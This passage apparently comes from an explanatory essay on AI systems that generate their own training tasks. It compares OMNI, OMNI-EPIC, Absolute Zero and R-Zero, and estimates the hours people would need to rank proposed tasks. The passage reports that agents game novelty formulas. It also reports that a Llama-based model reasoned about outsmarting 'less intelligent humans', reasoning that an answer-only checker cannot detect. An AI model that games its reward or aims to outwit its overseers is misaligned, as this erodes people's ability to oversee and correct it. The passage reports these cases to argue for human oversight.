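| OMNI in Crafter | Researchers | The game's code | Language model, with the researchers' examples |
| OMNI in the kitchen | Language model | Code from the language model | Language model |
| OMNI-EPIC | Language model | Code from the language model | Language model |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Program executor | Nothing beyond difficulty |
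| R-Zero | Challenger | Solver's majority vote | Nothing beyond difficulty |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model can fill the last column because people constantly write about what they find interesting or dull. Formulas for novelty have a poor record, since agents find trivial ways to score well on them. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a model working from a growing archive might also identify interesting tasks unlike anything in human writing, but they leave this for future research.

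Zhao and colleagues give less weight to what interests people. They argue that tasks from people might teach little to a system more intelligent than people, so they let the model look for tasks it can learn from. But one of their models, trained from Meta's Llama, wrote while reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". An executor that checks only answers cannot detect such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these systems still need oversight, even if nobody has to write the tasks.

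In the OMNI paper, Zhang and colleagues also see a need for human judgement. They expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a task generator is trained to satisfy it, and they propose correcting the model with further human judgements, much as people's comparisons of video clips corrected a learned reward. So the disagreement is mostly about how far systems can rely on text before they need people's judgements.

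Knowledge learned from text probably helps a lot in excluding pointless tasks. A language model could rank washing plates above breaking them into exactly four pieces, which the older skill generators could not do. But a task that interests people may not be worth practising. People write a great deal about picking locks, yet few want a household robot to practise it on their doors. General text also doesn't record whether a particular family wants the robot to touch its grandmother's plates, so someone has to ask the family or watch what they do.

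People can rank a small set of proposed tasks themselves. Sorting 200 tasks by how worthwhile they are takes roughly 1,500 comparisons, or less than two hours at the rate of the people who taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Sorting a million would take about 20 million comparisons, or some 22,000 hours. At that size people can judge only a sample, and a model has to extend their judgements to the rest.
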